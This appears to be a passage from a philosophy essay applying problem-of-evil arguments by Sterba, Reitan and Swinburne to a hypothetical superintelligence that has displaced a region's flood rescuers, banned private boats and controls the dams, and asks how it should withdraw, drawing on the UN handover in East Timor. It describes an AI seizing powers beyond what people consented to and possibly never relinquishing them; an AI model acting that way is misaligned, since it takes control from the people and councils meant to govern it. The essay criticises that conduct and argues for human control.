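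Sterba, in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, accepts that God may leave people free to imagine crimes, intend them and take the first steps. He also accepts that God need not prevent minor wrongs. His question is about the last stage of a serious crime, such as the moment before a torturer begins. He sets out three requirements:

- Anyone who can easily prevent the horrendous consequences of a wrong, without violating anybody's rights, must do so.
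- Nobody may permit such consequences merely to give people a good that they would morally prefer not to have. A rape gives other people the opportunity to console the victim, but they would prefer that someone had prevented the rape.
- Nobody may permit such consequences to provide a good to which people have no right, when there are countless unobjectionable ways of providing it.

Sterba thinks both believers and atheists should accept these requirements. He argues that if a good and all-powerful God existed, he would meet them, and wrongdoing would have no horrendous consequences. Because it does have such consequences, Sterba concludes that no such God exists.

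He also compares God with a just state, which restricts the freedom of attackers to protect the more important freedom of their victims. The comparison is even closer for a superintelligence that already polices a region. When it sees a man raise a knife, it can stop him with little effort and without violating anyone's rights, and if the victim has called for help, it doesn't need to have been watching.

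Reitan (2022), in *Divine Omnipotence, Divine Sovereignty and Moral Constraints on the Prevention of Evil*, replies that Sterba starts with the wrong question. Before asking what could justify God in permitting a horror, we should ask what could justify God in interfering with someone's freedom, which Reitan treats as wrong in itself unless there is a sufficient reason. People usually have such a reason because they can't undo a horror, so if they let one happen, they fail the victim permanently. On the traditional view, God can restore a victim's life so completely that it loses none of its value. God therefore has another way of being good to the victim, and may lack our justification for interfering. Reitan's analogy is a teacher watching a playground bully and wondering whether to wait until the bully threatens a harm she couldn't repair.

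On this view, a superintelligence's reasons to intervene depend on what it can repair. It might stand back from a fraud if it could return the money, or from a fist fight if it could mend a broken nose. But it can't bring back the dead, so it has the same reason to stop a murder as anyone else.

Floods are easier than murders, because a rescuer can pull a man out of the water without interfering with anyone's freedom.

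### A policy of leaving people alone

A defender might reply that we should judge the superintelligence by its general policy rather than by its response to each flood. Perhaps its policy is to leave human affairs alone, and if it made an exception whenever someone was about to die, it would soon be running everything.

Some theists think God has such a policy. *The Sovereignty of Humanity and Social Responsibility for Evil Prevention* (2021) suggests that God gave humanity full sovereignty over the Earth at the creation and never intervenes to prevent evils, just as one state may not interfere in the territory of another. Sterba's requirements assume that God rules the world, so they would not apply. Molto (2023) makes a similar appeal in *Human sovereignty and the logical problem of evil*, and argues that all three requirements could be true without supporting atheism. But he is writing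 mainly about harm that people do, and says he has little to add about natural disasters.

Reitan's second argument is closer to the case of the superintelligence. He imagines a Superman so powerful that his interventions against criminals and exploitative companies become public policy, whatever the elected government decides. Even if his principles are good, people could object that they never agreed to his rule. Similarly, if God prevented even a fraction of the horrors that God could prevent, God would become the world's government, which might be wrong without people's consent. Very powerful agents may therefore face moral limits that weaker ones don't. Reitan claims only that this view is plausible, and that Sterba has to refute it before claiming to have disproved God's existence.

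This is a good reason for a superintelligence not to take over. But one that already runs the police and the rescue services has become the kind of ruler that Reitan describes, and staying away from one flood doesn't change that. Reitan concedes to Sterba that if God governed the world as a state does, God would not be good in anything like the sense in which we call a state good. He therefore thinks believers should hope God is not the world's ruler, but a superintelligence that rules a region can't be excused on the grounds that it isn't a ruler.

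One clear advantage of a general policy is that people can plan around it. Nobody could plan around a superintelligence that rescued everyone ten times and then stopped. But a policy of rescuing everyone who doesn't refuse would be just as general, and people could plan around that too.

### Being responsible for one another

The remaining reason, that people should look after each other, fits natural disasters best. In *The Problem of Evil*, Swinburne (1995) argues that being responsible for one another is a great good for people, and that they have little responsibility if they can't do each other serious harm or fail each other badly. He imagines a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but watches the elder son's every move and intervenes as soon as he does anything wrong. The elder son could fairly complain that his father isn't really sharing the work. Swinburne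 calls a world without serious dangers a "toy-world", in which God would keep all the important choices.

He thinks God may permit an evil for the sake of some good only under four conditions. God must have no other morally permissible way to bring about the good, must actually bring it about, and must have the right to permit the evil. The expected value of permitting the evil must also be positive, which means roughly that the good is worth the risk.

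The superintelligence will have trouble claiming the right to let people suffer for their own good or someone else's. Swinburne says that nobody has this right over a stranger, but that a parent has it to some extent over a child, because much of the good in the child's life comes from the parent, who is entitled to take a little of it back. On his view, God gives far more and so may take back more, but must remain on balance a benefactor to each person, if necessary by compensating her after death. A superintelligence that has rescued a man five times has given him some years of life, but it didn't create him, and it can't compensate him once he has drowned. It has given even less to a woman who moved to the region last month.

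Even parents have only a limited right to let their children suffer. *Is Theism Incompatible with the Pauline Principle?* quotes Sterba's example where parents let someone brutally assault their children so that another person can grow morally by comforting them. Sterba expects everyone to condemn the parents. The examples of what parents may do in *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering* are mostly much milder, such as sending a child to a school she won't enjoy. In the harshest, parents in a war zone allow a painful bone marrow transplant from one baby because it is the only way to save the baby's twin. Swinburne also says a state may conscript young adults to fight a cruel oppressor, although some may die. In both cases, people suffer to prevent something terrible from happening to others, whereas the superintelligence lets people drown to make others more responsible.

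Swinburne might answer that the 700 did not die in vain. He thinks being of use to others is a good for the person who is of use, even if they had no choice. He mentions people whose deaths in a rail crash lead to better signals, and the campaigns for better flood defences that followed Hurricane Katrina. The deaths in the eleventh flood might likewise persuade the region to rebuild its rescue service.

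But a railway manager who foresaw a crash couldn't justifiably let it happen in order to get better signals. He would have to warn the board. Similarly, the superintelligence could have published its forecast and organised a rescue drill, so allowing the deaths fails Swinburne's first condition, that there is no other permissible way to bring about the good. It also seems to violate the principle behind Sterba's second requirement, since the survivors would surely rather have learned responsibility in some other way.

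### The missing rescuers

In Swinburne's example, the elder son can look after his brother. Suppose instead that the father has carried both boys across every river for ten years and has never let the elder one learn to swim. If he now leaves them in deep water and tells the elder son to take care of the younger, he is giving the boy a job he has kept him from learning to do, rather than sharing his work with him.

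This suggests an argument against the superintelligence. If restraint is meant to leave people free to rescue each other, some people must be able to do it. They need boats, crews and skill, and the superintelligence has displaced most of the people who had them. The argument isn't taken from any of these theologians and philosophers, who are discussing a God who did not replace earlier human rescuers.

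In the eleventh flood, local crews can save 300 people, but nobody in the region can reach the other 700. Restraint does some good for the first group, because it lets neighbours carry out rescues that the superintelligence would otherwise have done for them. But leaving the other 700 in the water gives nobody the chance to save them, so their deaths don't add to the freedom that was supposed to justify them.

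It could have left people just as free without any deaths, by waiting until the local crews had saved everyone they could and then rescuing the rest. Sterba suggests something similar for God. As Reitan explains it, God could make sure that people who try to stop a horror succeed. When people could have helped but didn't try, God could let things turn out worse, though never horrendously, so people's choices would still matter. In a flood, the superintelligence could save every life but leave people to protect their own houses, shelter their neighbours and clear up afterwards.

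Swinburne might say that this turns rescue into a game, since nobody would die if the crews failed. But a lifeboat crew often has a helicopter in reserve, and we don't think that makes its work a game. The crew still saves people, and they spend less time in cold water if it reaches them before the helicopter would.

Part of this argument would apply even if the superintelligence hadn't displaced anyone. Under the old services, 100 people in each flood were beyond the reach of any human rescuer, and leaving them to drown gave nobody else a chance to save them. But a superintelligence that had displaced nobody could say it was respecting the region's decision about how many lifeboats to pay for. It can't say this about boats it banned. It has a better case where the council freely cut its crews, knowing that the superintelligence might stop rescuing people, though that hardly justifies its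 inaction to a tourist or a child who had no say in the council's decision.

The superintelligence can try other ways of rebuilding a region's rescue service before it lets anyone drown. This weakens the argument that someone has to go without rescue first because the region will train new rescuers only when it needs them.

### How to withdraw

The best time to prepare for a handover is before the takeover is complete. If the superintelligence had left some of the work to local crews in each of the first ten floods, the crews would have kept their boats and the skills that lapse without practice. Once it has displaced them, it should begin the handover by lifting the ban on private boats, which it can do without stopping its rescues.

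The superintelligence should also give notice early enough for people to prepare. It should tell them when and where it will stop, and how many people the local crews will then have to save. A council that can't afford new boats gains little from notice alone, so the superintelligence should return what it took or help to replace it.

Local crews should then answer calls first, with the superintelligence ready to help. They would get practice in real floods, and everyone could see how many people the crews saved. The superintelligence should reduce its help only as the crews become able to replace it.

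Even after a full handover, the superintelligence should remain ready to help in catastrophes. Crews that can save 900 people are adequate for the usual flood, which endangers 1,000. But if a dam broke and endangered 5,000, they would be unable to save 4,100. The old services would have done no better, so the superintelligence may not owe this help as compensation for displacing them. It should help anyway, because no region can keep enough crews for a disaster that comes once in a century, and people are unlikely to become dependent on help that comes so rarely.

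Finally, people must be able to refuse the handover. If they can't, the superintelligence is again deciding how they should live, even though it now wants them to be self-reliant. An elderly man who lives alone may want to keep its full protection. The council may decide to keep it permanently as the region's rescuer, but under the council's orders. This would disappoint anyone who hoped residents would rescue each other, but residents would still be running their own lives.

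### The cost of leaving at once

Suppose local crews can save 300 people in the eleventh flood and 100 more in each flood after that. The table compares what happens if the superintelligence withdraws at once with what would have happened under the old services.

| Flood | Local crews can save | Deaths if the superintelligence withdraws at once | Deaths under the old services | Extra rescues needed to reach 900 |
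|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 300 | 700 | 100 | 600 |
| 12th | 400 | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| 13th | 500 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 14th | 600 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 15th | 700 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 16th | 800 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | 2,700 | 600 | 2,100 |

In the seventeenth flood, the local crews can save 900 people, as many as the old services did. If the superintelligence withdraws immediately, 2,700 people will have died by then, compared with 600 under the old services. It can prevent the 2,100 additional deaths by rescuing that many people over six floods, fewer than it used to rescue in three.

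It would be perverse, though, for the superintelligence to stop at 900 rescues in each flood and let the last 100 people drown. The figure of 900 marks when the region has regained its lost capacity. Until then, the superintelligence should save everyone the crews can't reach, because it can do so easily.

A defender of immediate withdrawal may object that the table is unfair because people learn faster when lives depend on them. Suppose, then, that local capacity grows by 200 per flood after immediate withdrawal, twice as fast as in the table, but by only 50 per flood while the superintelligence covers the gap. After immediate withdrawal, capacity reaches 900 in the fourteenth flood, but 1,500 people die before then, 1,200 more than under the old services. If the superintelligence covers the gap, capacity doesn't reach 900 until the twenty-third flood, but there are no extra deaths. Even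 on these assumptions, the defender has to say that rebuilding the rescue service nine floods sooner is worth 1,200 lives.

### East Timor

A real handover can go wrong in ways these figures leave out. In August 1999, the people of East Timor voted to leave Indonesia, which had invaded in 1975. Indonesian security forces set militias on them, and about 1,500 people died. The UN then governed the territory until independence in May 2002 and kept executive powers over security until May 2004. In 2006, the new country's army and police fought each other.

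A commission of inquiry's report, United Nations (2006), traces part of the trouble to how both forces began under UN administration. The police started with a core of officers who had served in the Indonesian police. For the army, the UN gave in to pressure from the resistance leader Xanana Gusmão and let the guerrilla force FALINTIL choose the recruits. This shut out the leaders of FRETILIN, the party that won the 2001 election. The commission found that many people doubted the legitimacy of both forces because of how they had been created.

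In January 2006, soldiers complained of discrimination against people from the west of the country, and in March the army's commander announced that he was dismissing nearly 600 soldiers. Fighting began at the end of April. The interior minister armed groups of civilians with police rifles, and the army also armed civilians. On 25 May, after a gun battle at police headquarters, UN officers arranged a ceasefire, collected the policemen's weapons and led them away on foot under a UN flag. Soldiers opened fire and killed eight of the policemen. Up to 38 people died in the crisis, and about 150,000 fled their homes.

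Human Rights Watch calls the shooting a massacre and says UN personnel were surrendering the policemen to the soldiers. According to UN News' *UN commission of inquiry issues report on violent crisis that shook Timor-Leste* (2006), the commission called for the prosecution of the interior minister, the defence minister and the head of the army for illegally transferring weapons to civilians. It found the head of the army was not criminally responsible for the shooting, though he had not done everything he could to prevent or stop the confrontation.

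The United Nations commission explained the crisis largely by weak state institutions and weak rule of law, which it placed in a long history of political violence. This doesn't show that the UN left too early or that staying longer would have prevented the fighting. Also, unlike the superintelligence, which displaced a working rescue service, the UN had not displaced a trusted police force.

But the crisis does show that a country can acquire more means of protection without becoming safer. The government had been unable to get weapons for two new police units while the UN had executive powers, but the day after those powers ended, it received 180 assault rifles from Malaysia. In May 2006, the interior minister armed civilians with some of them. A flood region could likewise have enough boats and crews to save 900 people but save far fewer, because crews from one valley wouldn't help the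 next. Residents might distrust the crews as the superintelligence's agents if it chose them, and if it let one local faction choose them, everyone outside that faction might distrust them. The superintelligence should therefore stay in reserve for some time after there seem to be enough boats and crews, until the crews have worked together in real floods and residents trust them.

### Whether the withdrawal would ever end

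One objection to leaving in stages is that the protector may never leave. While the superintelligence rescues everyone the crews can't reach, the council has little reason to pay for more crews, and it cut them for the same reason before. If the superintelligence also decides when the crews are ready, it can always point out that they would lose people it could save. The region would then stay as dependent on it as before.

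The council could agree on a test in advance and have someone other than the superintelligence apply it. For example, the handover might be complete once local crews had saved 900 people in each of three floods. The test shouldn't require them to save all 1,000, because no human service ever did. The region could also pay into a training fund for every person the superintelligence had to rescue. This would give the council a financial reason to rebuild without delay, and no one would die if it was slow.

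A fixed deadline would be simpler but more dangerous. In the table's example, suppose the superintelligence covers the gap for three floods and then leaves, even if the crews aren't ready. Over the next three floods, 900 people die, compared with 300 under the old services. A deadline makes more sense for the powers it has taken, such as control of the dams and the right to ban boats. It can return those without waiting for the crews to learn their work, and it would be much less worrying if it rescued people at the council's request than if it gave the council orders.

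East Timor also gives some reason to think a staged withdrawal can be completed. After the 2006 crisis, UN police took over policing again. They handed it back district by district between 2009 and 2011, and the UN mission left at the end of 2012. But the governments paying for the UN wanted it to finish, and a superintelligence might face no such pressure.

These measures can't guarantee that the crews will recover. Suppose they never save more than 500 people per flood, even with money and training. The superintelligence must then either stay indefinitely or leave, in which case 400 people whom the old services would have saved will die in every flood. It should stay unless those people themselves refuse its help, because it is partly responsible for their having no one else to rescue them. The council can keep looking for a way to manage without it while it continues the rescues.
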